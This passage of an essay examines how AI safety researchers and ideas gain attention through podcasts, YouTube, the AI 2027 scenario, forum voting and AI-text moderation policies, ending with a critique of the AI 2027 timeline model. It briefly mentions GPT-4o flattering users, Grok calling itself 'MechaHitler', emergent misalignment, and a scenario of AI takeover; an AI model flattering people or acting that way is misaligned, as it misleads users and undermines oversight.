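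Writers who use a forum mainly for distribution also have to choose the right one. Kniejski (2025), in *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma and topic*, studied posts that appeared on both the EA Forum and LessWrong, using EA Forum karma as a proxy for quality. Posts about AI safety attracted more interest on LessWrong than posts about other causes. Within AI safety, LessWrong karma rose most with quality for posts about risks, predictions and imagined futures. Posts with similar karma on both sites may still get different amounts of discussion. In 2024 Nathan Young, who writes about forecasting, had a post with about the same karma on each, but it had 36 comments on LessWrong and 6 on the EA Forum. He said that if he were going to concentrate on forecasting articles, he would write them for LessWrong.

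## Whom do podcasts and online video make prominent?

Anyone can start a newsletter, but podcast guests have to be invited, and the host usually decides alone whom to invite. On forums, users share that power through their votes. In AI safety, a guest often gets two hours or more to explain their work to people who have never read it. The guest also gains some of the host's credibility, because listeners who trust the host will assume the guest was invited for a good reason.

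Most viewers don't watch a whole interview. Michaël Trazzi interviews safety researchers on the YouTube channel The Inside View. In the discussion under *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), he reported that viewers watched an average of 12% of his most popular podcasts, compared with about 40% of a good 12-minute video. At that rate, the average viewer would watch about 14 minutes of a two-hour interview.

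Short clips can reach many more people than full episodes. Trazzi also posts clips on TikTok, mostly from other people's interviews, and the most popular has had 1.4 million views. About 217,000 people watched it to the end. It brought 11,000 new followers to Trazzi rather than to the speaker, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who was already well known. An unknown researcher would probably gain more from 14 minutes with a listener who chose the episode than from appearing for a few seconds in a million TikTok feeds.

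### Specialist and general programmes

*Media channels*, a directory that AISafety.com updated in March 2026, lists eight podcasts and 14 YouTube channels. Two of the podcasts are readings of posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum. They cover every curated post and every post with at least 125 karma, so forum votes still help decide what their listeners hear. The others depend on a host's or editor's choices. Three of them have very different audiences:

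| Podcast | What guests mostly discuss | Published audience |
|---|---|---|
| AXRP | Their own research | No figure, but the host calls it small |
| The 80,000 Hours Podcast | AI and other pressing problems, and how to work on them | About 127,000 subscribers on three platforms, November 2025 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | AI, history, biology, economics | Over a million YouTube subscribers, September 2026 |

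These figures aren't strictly comparable. The 80,000 Hours total comes from Michelle Hutchinson's *Changes to the 80k podcast* (2025) and may count twice anyone who subscribes on both Spotify and YouTube. The Dwarkesh Podcast figure comes from CreatorDB, a company that tracks online video makers. Subscribers also don't watch everything, and 80,000 Hours itself says its interviews reach tens of thousands of people, some of them in government.

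AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is the most specialised. Its host, Daniel Filan, talks to researchers about subjects such as infra-Bayesianism and attribution-based parameter decomposition, which few people outside the field would choose to listen to. He tells listeners that the audience is small enough that one person's feedback can help him improve the show. A small audience limits a guest's visibility more than their reputation, because anyone who can follow such an episode is probably qualified to judge the guest.

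By mid-2026, Filan had listed 58 episodes with 56 different guests. Only Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, Vanessa Kosoy and Caspar Oesterheld had appeared twice. Most of the guests are technical researchers, but they also include two law professors and the journalist Shakeel Hashim. Nobody seems to have published a count of guests by employer for any of the three podcasts. Such a count would have to record where guests worked when they appeared, because people change jobs. Jan Leike, for example, was at OpenAI when he appeared on AXRP in 2023 and joined Anthropic the following year.

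On *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, guests are more likely to talk about their careers. Neel Nanda first explained mechanistic interpretability on AXRP, in an episode that helps listeners judge his research. He later explained on Wiblin and Rodriguez's show how he came to lead a safety team at Google DeepMind at 26, which he attributed mostly to luck and partly to "maximising my luck surface area". This later episode presents him as someone to imitate.

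Appearing on one podcast may make it easier to get invited onto another. Barnes and Buck Shlegeris had both been on AXRP before they appeared in 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon* (2025). We can't tell whether the earlier interviews helped, since both ran or helped run research organisations that any host covering AI safety would have noticed.

Listeners have complained that 80,000 Hours draws its guests from too narrow a group. About 80% of its episodes are now about AI, and several EA Forum users told Hutchinson that they listened less or had stopped recommending it. Yarrow Bouchard suggested inviting well-known sceptics of current AI methods, such as François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun. Another user wanted guests from more countries, faiths and backgrounds. Rob Wiblin, the main host, agreed that the show had become too narrow and said he needed more unexpected guests.

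But he also described an incentive to keep repeating the same arguments. Most of the podcast's recent growth had come from YouTube, which recommends episodes to people who don't subscribe. An interview that repeats familiar arguments may bore regular listeners but still persuade new ones. The same incentive favours guests who explain the standard case well over those with something unusual to add.

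### How Dwarkesh Patel finds guests

Dwarkesh Patel started the Dwarkesh Podcast as a student and nearly gave it up several times. By 2024 he had an audience of hundreds of thousands but was releasing only one interview every two weeks. In a progress update, he said he chose guests by asking whether he would learn a lot from spending two weeks preparing for the interview, and that he refused most people who asked to come on.

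Fame mattered little to Patel's audience. His most popular guest was Sarah Paine, a historian he called an obscure intellectual. He had asked on Twitter whom he should interview about the Second World War, and the writer Tanner Greer recommended her. Patel had feared that an episode with the AI researchers Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas would be too technical, but it did better than the previous two, which featured famous chief executives.

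Bricken and Douglas were also Patel's friends, and he thought this was part of the reason the episode worked. He had met Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, at a private conference before interviewing him in 2024. A researcher who knows the host or someone the host trusts has an advantage over a stranger who emails.

In January 2026 Patel advertised for part-time scouts in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Hiring scouts to help me find guests*. He offered $100 an hour for five to ten hours a week and wanted roughly one scout for each of five areas: biology, history, economics, mathematics and physics, and AI and hardware. Five scouts would cost him $2,500 to $5,000 a week. The scouts would also compile reading to help him prepare. Applicants had to pitch a guest and describe themselves briefly.

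Patel was looking for deep experts who could connect their subject to many others. He thought academics often showed this ability in conversation but not in their published work, so he wanted scouts, such as graduate students and postdocs, who already knew who gave the best talk at the last big conference. Most researchers who pitched themselves were doing work he considered important but too self-contained for a broad discussion.

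A safety researcher with one excellent result would probably fail this test. Patel praised the geneticist David Reich, his second most popular guest, for qualifying his claims and then speculating anyway. Someone equally knowledgeable who refuses to go beyond the data is less likely to be invited. Patel's scouts help him find people outside his own network, but he can still easily miss a good researcher whom none of them has met.

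Some effective altruists saw the job as a chance to influence public debate. Birnbaum urged EA Forum users to apply because the podcast was likely to shape discussion of advanced AI, and Toby Tremlett replied that he would love an effective altruist to work on it.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the clearest case of a safety work that became famous outside the forums. It is a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote it and published it on its own website in April 2025. Patel released a long interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander the same day.

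Most of the audience figures for *AI 2027* come from Lightcone, which built its website. Lightcone said that by late 2025 people had viewed the scenario more than 9 million times, and that the two most popular YouTube videos about it had about 9 million and 4 million views. It also counted many hundreds of news stories in over a dozen languages and said that the US vice president had read the scenario. Its best guess was that articles, videos and posts about it had reached around 100 million people.

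Lightcone published these numbers in a fundraising appeal that also claimed about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact, so it had an interest in making that impact look large. Anyone can check the video views on YouTube. The 100 million figure is much less certain, because the two biggest videos account for only 13 million views, and some people will have seen several of the videos and articles. Lightcone did, however, think the scenario's timelines were too short.

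Lightcone supported its claim to 30% by pointing out that many other teams had since asked it for similar websites. Those requests are good evidence that people admired the design, but they don't show how many people would have read the scenario on a plainer site.

The larger of the two videos came from AI in Context, a new channel run by 80,000 Hours. Its team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the 34-minute film had nearly two million in its first week and 8.9 million by December, according to Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*. It cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched, and brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers.

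80,000 Hours had a head start because it could promote the video to the 500,000 people on its mailing list. But the proportion of people who clicked on the video rose as YouTube began recommending it to strangers, so the mailing list can't explain most of the success. Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme, gave some of the credit to the topic. The BBC World Service's video about *AI 2027* was also unusually successful, and another YouTuber's did about eight times as well as her average. Yet the 80,000 Hours channel's second film, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million views by December, so *AI 2027* wasn't the only reason people watched. Hank Green, a popular science presenter, told his followers to watch that film twice, but Messinger saw no clear rise in views from his recommendation.

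Much of the attention went to the presenter, Aric Floyd, a former actor. Commenters praised his voice and delivery, and some guessed that he was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect. Before the video, few people in AI safety would have called him a public face of the field. A viewer could easily remember Floyd and the story without knowing who wrote it.

*AI 2027* changed its authors' standing by different amounts. Alexander already had one of the largest readerships of any writer in the field. Kokotajlo was well known within AI safety for a 2021 forecast on LessWrong and his public departure from OpenAI in 2024, but much less known outside the field. The trading firm Jane Street chose him for an October 2026 panel on whether AI would cause an intelligence explosion. In November he returned to Patel's podcast to debate the researcher Ege Erdil. According to the podcast's show notes,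 Kokotajlo thinks the chance of such an explosion before 2029 is more than 50%. The other three authors weren't part of the launch interview, and the scenario's title is probably far better known than their names.

Kokotajlo rose to prominence partly because of Patel's interview. The website, the press coverage and the later videos also helped, as did the rapid progress of AI, which made people more eager to hear from someone who had forecast it.

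### Which video makers give the most for the money?

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared ten channels and podcasts by how much useful attention they got for each dollar. Chen's organisation, Manifund, funds such videos and was considering doing more of it, as the newsletter version of the comparison disclosed. Their measure was:

$$\frac{\text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m}{\text{cost}}$$

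*Q*<sub>a</sub> is the importance of the audience, where a person picked at random from the whole world scores 1. *Q*<sub>f</sub> is how well a minute of the video conveys its message compared with a minute by Robert Miles, who has made AI safety videos for about a decade. *Q*<sub>m</sub> runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the scorer wants viewers to hear. The costs include the value of unpaid work, minus any income from advertising and sponsors.

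Abramovitch and Chen used creators' viewing data where they had it and otherwise assumed that people watched a third of each video. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They estimated that paying YouTube to promote an existing video would buy about 8 minutes per dollar, before adjusting for quality. AI Species, a documentary channel, and The Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, were among the best, and AI in Context did well despite its expensive production.

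Michael Dickens, another EA Forum user, recalculated the ranking without the quality scores. The first column below shows views per dollar. The second shows the geometric mean of two ratios: each channel's views per dollar relative to the average, and its viewing minutes per dollar relative to the average.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trazzi's TikTok account | 217 | 0.85 |
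| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles AI Safety | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Trazzi's clips rank first by views but fifth when viewing time is also counted. Jeff Kaufman argued that such rankings depend on the choice of measure. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, because the most important points come first. The formula scores the hour-long video higher because its viewing time totals 240 million minutes, against 200 million for the introduction. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a very short video. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, added that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less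 per view for short videos than for long ones.

Several of the original numbers were also wrong or disputed. The Future of Life Institute's 17 million views covered its whole channel, including films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Trazzi counted about 1 million for the podcast. If the $500,000 cost estimate was right, that would cut the podcast's views per dollar from 35 to about 2.

Trazzi also said that the comparison had undercounted his TikTok viewing time roughly tenfold and overstated his costs threefold. With his figures, the account scored 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18. Abramovitch stood by the higher cost because Trazzi had worked for weeks without pay. Even with Abramovitch's cost of $26,000, Trazzi's viewing time would give a score of about 120, more than six times the published score.

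The quality scores are even less certain. Abramovitch gave the TikTok account a combined quality of 0.1, and Trazzi gave it 1.0. Neither number is a measurement, and the difference between them changes the final score tenfold. I would trust the comparison to separate channels that differ by a factor of 50, but not by a factor of three.

The most useful evidence on reputation comes from Abramovitch, who asked roughly 50 people which AI safety video makers they watched or liked while he was preparing the comparison. Everyone named Miles first, although several channels had more views, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. Nobody named Patel, apparently because they didn't think of him as an AI safety YouTuber. Trazzi thought Miles had an advantage because he started early and shows his face. Rational Animations had the most views in the comparison, but its videos are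 cartoons, so viewers have no presenter to remember.

Viewing time also doesn't measure what people do afterwards. In 2025 the channel Siliconversations made a video urging viewers to email their political representatives about AI, and the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. Trazzi believed a Rational Animations video with 1.4 million views had produced far fewer, though he had no exact count. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns mainly through traditional media, uses surveys to measure whether people change their minds. Its founder reported that on average 22% of people exposed to its media work came to see AI as an existential risk and still did later.

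### How many people came to the field this way?

The best survey evidence predates the big videos. Hutchinson cites Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, in which 45% of those who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them mentioned its podcast, more than any of its other programmes. If that group was the roughly 125 people who listed 80,000 Hours among their top four influences, about 56 of the 350 respondents mentioned the podcast. In the 2024 EA Survey, the podcast did about as well as EA Global conferences when people said what had helped them have an impact.

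Both surveys covered more than AI safety, and neither result separates people who discovered the field through a podcast from those already interested who listened to learn more. The answers are also about one programme, so we can infer little from them about Patel's or Filan's listeners. Trazzi has met quite a few people in training programmes and safety organisations who found the field through The Inside View, but he called this anecdotal.

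There is even less evidence about online video. Messinger's team didn't have good data on who watched its films or whether the films changed anyone's behaviour. Its guesses at the value of an hour of viewing ranged from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. By those guesses, the *AI 2027* video's 1.4 million hours of viewing were worth between about 4,700 and 470,000 hours of reading. People who found AI safety through the video in 2025 may only now be applying for their first jobs, so a survey would have to include new entrants as well as established researchers.

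## Do forum votes still decide which ideas get attention?

A researcher who can't get invited onto a podcast can post on LessWrong, and a LessWrong user whose post gets few votes can start a newsletter. But the podcast's listeners may never open LessWrong. However many people a venue rejects, its gatekeeping has weakened if they can reach the same audience elsewhere, but not if they can only reach a different one.

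| Venue | Who decides | Main grounds | Can a rejected author reach the same readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and EA Forum frontpages | Voters and ranking code, once moderators approve the post | Whether users want to see more like it | Some of them, through X or a newsletter |
| AI Alignment Forum | Moderators and members | Trust in the author, or the quality of one post | Most of them, on LessWrong |
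| arXiv | Endorsers and volunteer moderators | Suitability and originality, but not correctness | Specialists, but few people who search only academic indexes |
| Laboratory blogs | The employer | Scientific merit and the company's image | Rarely, because the employer also reviews papers |
| X | Ranking code | Each user's predicted reactions | Those who also read a forum or newsletter |
| Substack | The writer | The writer's own | No one turns the writer away, but subscribers are hard to find |
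| Podcasts | The host | Whether the guest will interest the host and audience | Rarely, unless a similar programme invites them |

The last column is a judgement, because nobody seems to have followed posts that failed at one venue and counted how many of that venue's regular readers saw them elsewhere.

The answer also depends on what other venues accept. SocArXiv, a social science preprint server separate from arXiv, paused new AI papers in November 2025, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). For about three months it turned away papers that proposed or tested AI models or theorised about the future of AI, though it accepted some empirical research on AI in society. The pause was partly meant to encourage authors to distribute their work elsewhere. But arXiv had begun requiring peer review for computer science position papers the month before, so someone with an essay on where AI was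 heading could have been turned away by both servers.

### What one early vote can do

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether an early vote influences later voters, which would change a comment's final score by more than the early vote's own point. They ran the experiment on a website where users rate each other's comments on news stories. According to MIT News, they couldn't name the site for legal reasons, but Aral said it worked much like Reddit. Over five months, they studied 101,281 comments. They gave some, chosen at random, a single artificial vote up or down as soon as they appeared, and left the others alone for comparison.

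*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports that the artificial upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. The artificial downvote had no matching effect, because other users tended to correct it. Taylor's summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), calls the result path dependence, meaning that a rating depends partly on which votes happened to come first.

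The researchers found no such herding in comments on economics, IT, general news or a category called "fun". Of these, economics and IT are probably the closest to what people discuss on LessWrong, so the 25% figure may be too high for a forum of specialists.

In other ways the forums give early votes more power than the experiment did. A forum upvote moves a post up the frontpage, so it brings more readers as well as making them more favourable. A veteran's strong vote can also add nine points instead of one. Downvotes may do more lasting damage, because a new post with negative karma drops out of most readers' sight, and people can't correct an unfair downvote on a post they don't see. The forums' developers could measure these effects by repeating the experiment, since they already test new frontpages on some of their users.

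### Two suggestions to sue OpenAI

In Cheng's January 2025 discussion of the EA Forum's future, Ebenezer Dukakis gave an example of similar ideas getting very different votes. His comment proposing a lawsuit against OpenAI for violating its charter got 4 karma. About a week later, another user suggested suing OpenAI over its conversion to a for-profit company and got 173. Dukakis was glad someone had made the suggestion, but thought it had succeeded largely because its presentation made it seem rigorous.

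Jeff Kaufman saw nothing strange in the same two comments. He pointed out that Dukakis had included an argument and the other user hadn't, but he attributed the difference to where the comments appeared. Dukakis had replied to a comment on someone else's quick take, where few people would see his reply. The other user had posted a separate quick take, which the site displays much more prominently. Once people begin to vote a quick take up, more people see it, which brings more votes.

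Kaufman doubted that Dukakis's comment would have done well even as a quick take, because it gave strangers too little context to judge whether it was worth their time and didn't explain what a lawsuit would involve. He didn't think much of the popular version either. He thought a few minutes spent asking an AI model how a charity can legally become a business would have improved both.

Dukakis replied that the snowballing was part of the problem, because a small difference in how fast a post gains votes becomes a large difference in attention. Kaufman had cited "Let's think about slowing down AI", a popular post by the researcher Katja Grace, as proof that unusual ideas could succeed. Dukakis countered that it was a 45-minute read by a senior member of the community, and that if she had been too busy to write it, effective altruists might have taken far longer to consider the idea. He also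 recalled that after he put a fair amount of work into a post, another user told him in a short comment that he had put in too much, and that comment got more upvotes than his detailed one.

Kaufman is probably right about this pair. The second suggestion got 43 times as much karma as the first, while an early vote in the 2013 experiment raised the final rating by only a quarter. A gap that large almost certainly means far more people saw one comment than the other. But Dukakis chose the example because the gap was so striking, so we can't use it to estimate how often such gaps occur.

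His broader complaint still holds, though. An idea can get hundreds of points a week later if it is well placed, but the voters kept him from getting credit for this one. The delay did little harm to a movement that wants good ideas, but it took nearly all the recognition the idea could have brought to someone trying to build a reputation.

### Ways round the vote

Votes have lost some of their power over what the field talks about. In its appeal for 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure named two of the subjects that LessWrong users had discussed most in the previous year. One was how soon powerful AI would arrive, a debate prompted by the *AI 2027* scenario. The other was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts to misbehave in others. Lightcone attributed that discussion to research releases by the leading AI companies. The scenario had its own website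 and the companies had their own blogs, so people would have been talking about both subjects without LessWrong's votes. Voters could still raise or bury individual replies.

Moderators themselves sometimes point people to these other routes. In early 2026, EA Forum users voted to spend the forum's next debate week on whether countering democratic backsliding had become more urgent than traditional longtermist concerns, which are about humanity's long-run future. In *Toby Tremlett's Quick takes* (begun in 2023), Tremlett wrote that the forum's policy on political posts would very likely rule out the winning topic, and apologised for not checking before the vote. He reminded users that Substack and Twitter had no such policy. Aaron Gertler, who had led the work on the policy, thought the team should make an exception.

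The case that votes still matter depends largely on who reads the forums. LessWrong grew in 2025, some newsletters are reposted there, and podcast listeners hear readings of its most popular posts. Lightcone believes ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. It cites Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, as saying that a LessWrong post affected the government's response to COVID.

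Lightcone chose these examples for a fundraising appeal, and some of the other people it cited were more cautious. Matt Clifford, who chairs the British research agency ARIA, noticed that officials and researchers in China sorted AI risks into much the same categories as LessWrong and EA Forum posts do, but said he didn't know how much of this the forums had caused. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, considered LessWrong and the Alignment Forum the main public places online for detailed discussion of AI safety research agendas, and increasingly saw links to them in mainstream news. His opinion is more credible than most because his employer had stopped funding Lightcone and he said he felt no personal debt to it.

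But all this shows only that the forums' ideas reach people outside them, not that votes decide which ones do. Lightcone also quotes Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, who thought Gwern might have forecast AI's progress better than anyone. Gwern has a website with a large readership of its own, so Collison could easily have found those forecasts without the help of forum votes. Votes probably matter more for unknown writers. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, spends about two hours a day reading LessWrong and can look well beyond the top posts, but an executive with ten minutes will mostly see the posts that other users and the ranking software have put at the top.

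### AI-written posts

Both forums have recently shifted more work from voters to moderators, and AI-written text is one of the main reasons. The number of posts LessWrong rejected each month jumped in March 2025, which Lightcone blamed on a new version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model notorious for flattering its users. Lightcone then built automatic detection of AI text and a new screen for reviewing submissions, which cut the time moderators spent on them by roughly 40%.

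*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) barred first-time writers from including any AI-written text in a submission. Established users could include some if they improved it substantially and vouched for everything in it. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. Moderators could enforce the ban on newcomers' AI text when they reviewed a first post, before anyone voted on it.

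A year later the site became somewhat more permissive. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) introduced labelled blocks for AI-written text. In the discussion, a moderator who partly disagreed with the change worried more than colleagues did that such text would corrode the site's culture. The moderator argued that people who post on LessWrong implicitly vouch that each statement is interesting and belongs in the conversation, which is hard to do for sentences they didn't write.

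The obvious alternative is to let users vote down bad AI writing, but two anecdotes from the discussion of the 2025 policy suggest that they may not. One user noted that a comment written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, while the user's own unaided comment in the same thread had 1. Another had watched a post stay on the front page of Hacker News for several hours with about 70 upvotes, although this user considered it blatantly AI-written and "impressively vapid". The first anecdote is weak evidence against voting, because Claude's help may have produced a clearer comment. The second is more worrying, if the user judged the post correctly.

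In *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, Tremlett and Francis (2026) explain why they didn't want to rely on karma. They had seen many posts that looked good but, on a closer reading, contained no ideas or only a few bullet points' worth. Readers who discover this and vote such a post down have already wasted their time.

In May 2026, the EA Forum asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. This worked badly. Some careful people disclosed things they didn't need to, while others posted barely edited AI text and claimed to have revised it substantially. Since 3 July, the forum has scanned every new post with Pangram, a commercial detector, and labelled those that score high enough as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The team set the thresholds cautiously, so posts with a little AI writing may get no label. The forum doesn't label comments or quick takes.

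Users disagreed about what a label is for. Nick Laing, a frequent commenter, trusted karma to sort good research from bad but thought he couldn't use it to tell whether he was talking to a person. Brad West thought it was a mistake to focus on who had written the words, because someone could repeat an AI model's false findings in their own prose, or use a model to express a careful argument they had checked line by line. Both points are sound, and they suggest that a label is useful information about who wrote a post but a poor measure of its quality. The forum labels posts and lets readers decide, but its moderators move the worst ones off the frontpage, including most that are fully AI-written.

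The moderators' new power depends on recognising AI text. In 2025 a LessWrong moderator thought this had become much harder within a month or two and might soon be impossible. A year later, Tremlett and Francis were more confident and called the detector Pangram "remarkably accurate". But moderators can only check a detector against cases they can recognise themselves, so nobody records a mistake if an AI-written post fools both them and Pangram.

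### The EA Forum chooses an editor

AI text sped up a change that had already begun on the EA Forum. *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)* (Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues, 2023) reported on the test of a separate section for community posts. In June 2025, in *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes* (begun in 2024), Cheng announced that moderators could move new users' posts off the frontpage at their discretion. As a rule of thumb, she said, they could move a post they would otherwise have downvoted. A downvote takes a few points off a post and can be outvoted by other users, but a move can't, although Cheng invited anyone who spotted a mistake to report it.

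Laing worried about discouraging newcomers. Another user, Jason, pointed out that people sometimes create new accounts to post criticism anonymously. He wanted someone independent of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to approve the removal of certain critical posts. Cheng expected the rule to affect only a small proportion of new users, and few posts had been moved in its first days.

At least one change has favoured voters over moderators. In August 2025 the EA Forum adopted LessWrong's automatic rate limits on users with low karma or many recent downvotes. Votes can now affect whether someone can post as well as how many people see their posts. Jason feared that a small, committed group could use strong downvotes to silence people with unpopular views. He suggested applying the limits only when about two thirds of a user's votes were negative. Cheng promised to consider this once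 the team had more data.

By the time she left in 2026, Cheng no longer trusted the community to correct itself. She thought the forum should copy LessWrong's system for rejecting posts, even if fewer people posted. She said she would prefer a smaller, healthier forum to a larger one more like the rest of the internet. Tremlett took over, and on 28 July he made the forum's biggest move away from voting so far.

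This was the Featured page, a new homepage with posts that the moderators consider most likely to be valuable. The old frontpage became a second tab called "New & Upvoted", and logged-in users can make either their default. Tremlett (2026) explains in *The Featured Page* that a featured post must be engaging, clear and honest, and must contain an argument or information that could change how someone who wants to do the most good uses their money or career. The author doesn't have to agree with effective altruism but should engage with its way of thinking, such as its concern for how many people or animals a problem affects.

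Tremlett chose the posts himself during the trial. He estimated that moderators would add about six a week and voters about two. Voters can add a post by giving it more than 100 karma, a rule he included in case moderators had biases or blind spots. The rule doesn't apply to posts tagged as community discussion, announcements, updates from organisations or calls to action, although moderators can still feature these.

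Laing tested the criteria with five posts he admired. Tremlett said he would feature three of them, including one that asked why far-ultraviolet lamps, which can kill germs in the air, weren't in wider use. He probably wouldn't choose a motivational post about aiming high, or one arguing that effective altruism is a question and not an ideology. But the post about effective altruism would get in anyway, because votes would take it past 100 karma.

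Votes have the least power over critiques of CEA, where Tremlett's judgement is most open to question because he works there. He guessed that many critiques of CEA and the forum wouldn't qualify because they were firmly community posts. The 100-karma rule also excludes community posts, so a popular critique can't get onto the page without a moderator's help. Tremlett said he would feature a good argument for funding or founding an alternative to CEA, since it might change where money went, and he asked users to tell him if they thought he had drawn the line wrongly. An outside moderator with the power to feature such posts would be a better safeguard.

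Laing noticed that posts might also struggle to reach the 100-karma threshold if most visitors no longer saw them by default. Early luck could matter more too. If the 25% boost from the 2013 experiment applied here, one early upvote could take a post from 80 karma to 100, and the Featured page would then bring it even more readers. The user jackchang110 feared an echo chamber in which popular posts got more attention and unpopular ones got none, but admitted to being biased because the page would probably never include the questions they liked to ask. The objection applies more to the two posts a week that voters choose than to the six that moderators choose, because moderators can pick a post that nobody has upvoted, which would have sunk on the old frontpage.

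On 21 August, Tremlett announced that the team would keep the page and asked for ideas for a second version. The team had planned to judge the trial partly by how long logged-in users spent reading featured posts compared with other posts. On 24 August, a user named abrahamrowe wrote that the change had made him use the forum less. He said he could no longer tell where people were talking and had just found a relevant post that he had missed a week earlier. Tremlett replied that he had featured that post, and that under the old system such a specialised post would probably have got little karma and disappeared quickly.

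A post that Tremlett passes over can still reach everyone who opens "New & Upvoted". But he designed the Featured page partly for decision-makers who want a more selective forum, and these are the readers many authors most want to reach. If they stop opening "New & Upvoted", a post without a moderator's support will need more than 100 karma from everyone else before they see it.

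## Is work criticised less well when discussion is spread over many sites?

On a forum, a good objection can rise to the top of the comments. Anyone who opens the post later finds the objection, often with the author's answer beneath it, and can see what other readers thought of both. Nobody can force an author to answer, but silence under a popular objection looks bad. Other venues keep criticism further from the work:

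| Venue | Where a critic can reply | What later readers of the original see |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and EA Forum | Under the post | The criticism and any answers, usually with the highest-voted first |
| X | Under the post, or in a quote post to the critic's own followers | Some replies, in an order X's software sets, but few of the quote posts |
| Substack | Under the web version, or in another newsletter | The comments, unless they read only the email |
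| arXiv | Nowhere on the site, except in a paper of their own | The paper and its revisions, but no comments |

Custom explains part of the forums' advantage over Substack, since authors have some control over comments on both. Substack writers can delete comments, and experienced LessWrong authors can moderate the discussion under their own posts. X is poorly suited to long technical objections because most people who see a thread see only its first post. On arXiv, critics depend on a paper's readers looking elsewhere for objections.

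### titotal and the AI 2027 model

*AI 2027* came with a statistical model of when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does their best engineers' work much faster and more cheaply. On 19 June 2025, more than two months after the launch, the computational physicist and forum user titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) on Substack, the EA Forum and LessWrong. titotal had planned to ignore the scenario but looked at the code because the scenario kept spreading.

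The simpler version of the model extends a trend measured by METR in AI systems' "time horizon". This is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability, here 80%. The model's authors started from a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months. Eli Lifland, one of them, gave a 45% chance to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling time *T*₀ and a reduction *α*, the time needed for *n* doublings is:

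$$t_n = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

As *n* grows, this approaches *T*₀/*α*, which is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, which was titotal's main technical objection. To show the effect, we can calculate how long each curve takes to reach ten years of human work, Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder. The figures assume a 2,000-hour working year and exclude the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research.

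| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

On the second curve, a system 60 billion times worse would reach the same point only eight months later. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, had already tried a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the full model and found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. titotal accepted that a formula that eventually breaks down can be a fair approximation for a few years, but wanted evidence for this one. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months.

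### What the authors changed

Lifland had checked a draft of titotal's critique for factual errors. He replied on the EA Forum less than five hours after the critique appeared, speaking for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, and the same reply was posted on LessWrong. He offered titotal $500, withdrew one argument for the curve, and apologised for a graph that Kokotajlo had posted on Twitter and Scott Alexander had posted on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had called the graph *AI 2027*'s prediction, but it didn't come from the model. Lifland stood by the rest, including the claim that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

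In his quick reply, Lifland missed the most consequential error. titotal had run the model backwards and found it implied that AI research in 2022 was much slower than the model's authors believed. Lifland wrote that they hadn't looked deeply at that part of the critique and probably wouldn't.

The AI Futures Project did look into titotal's criticism, and late in 2025 it published a much longer answer in its newsletter, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. titotal had blamed the problem on a badly chosen formula, but the cause was a bug. The model assumed that AI would raise the speed of research from 1.1 to 8.5 times normal, and the code calculated the values in between by averaging the wrong quantities. Halfway through, it gave a speed of 3.06 times normal, when Lifland had intended 1.87.

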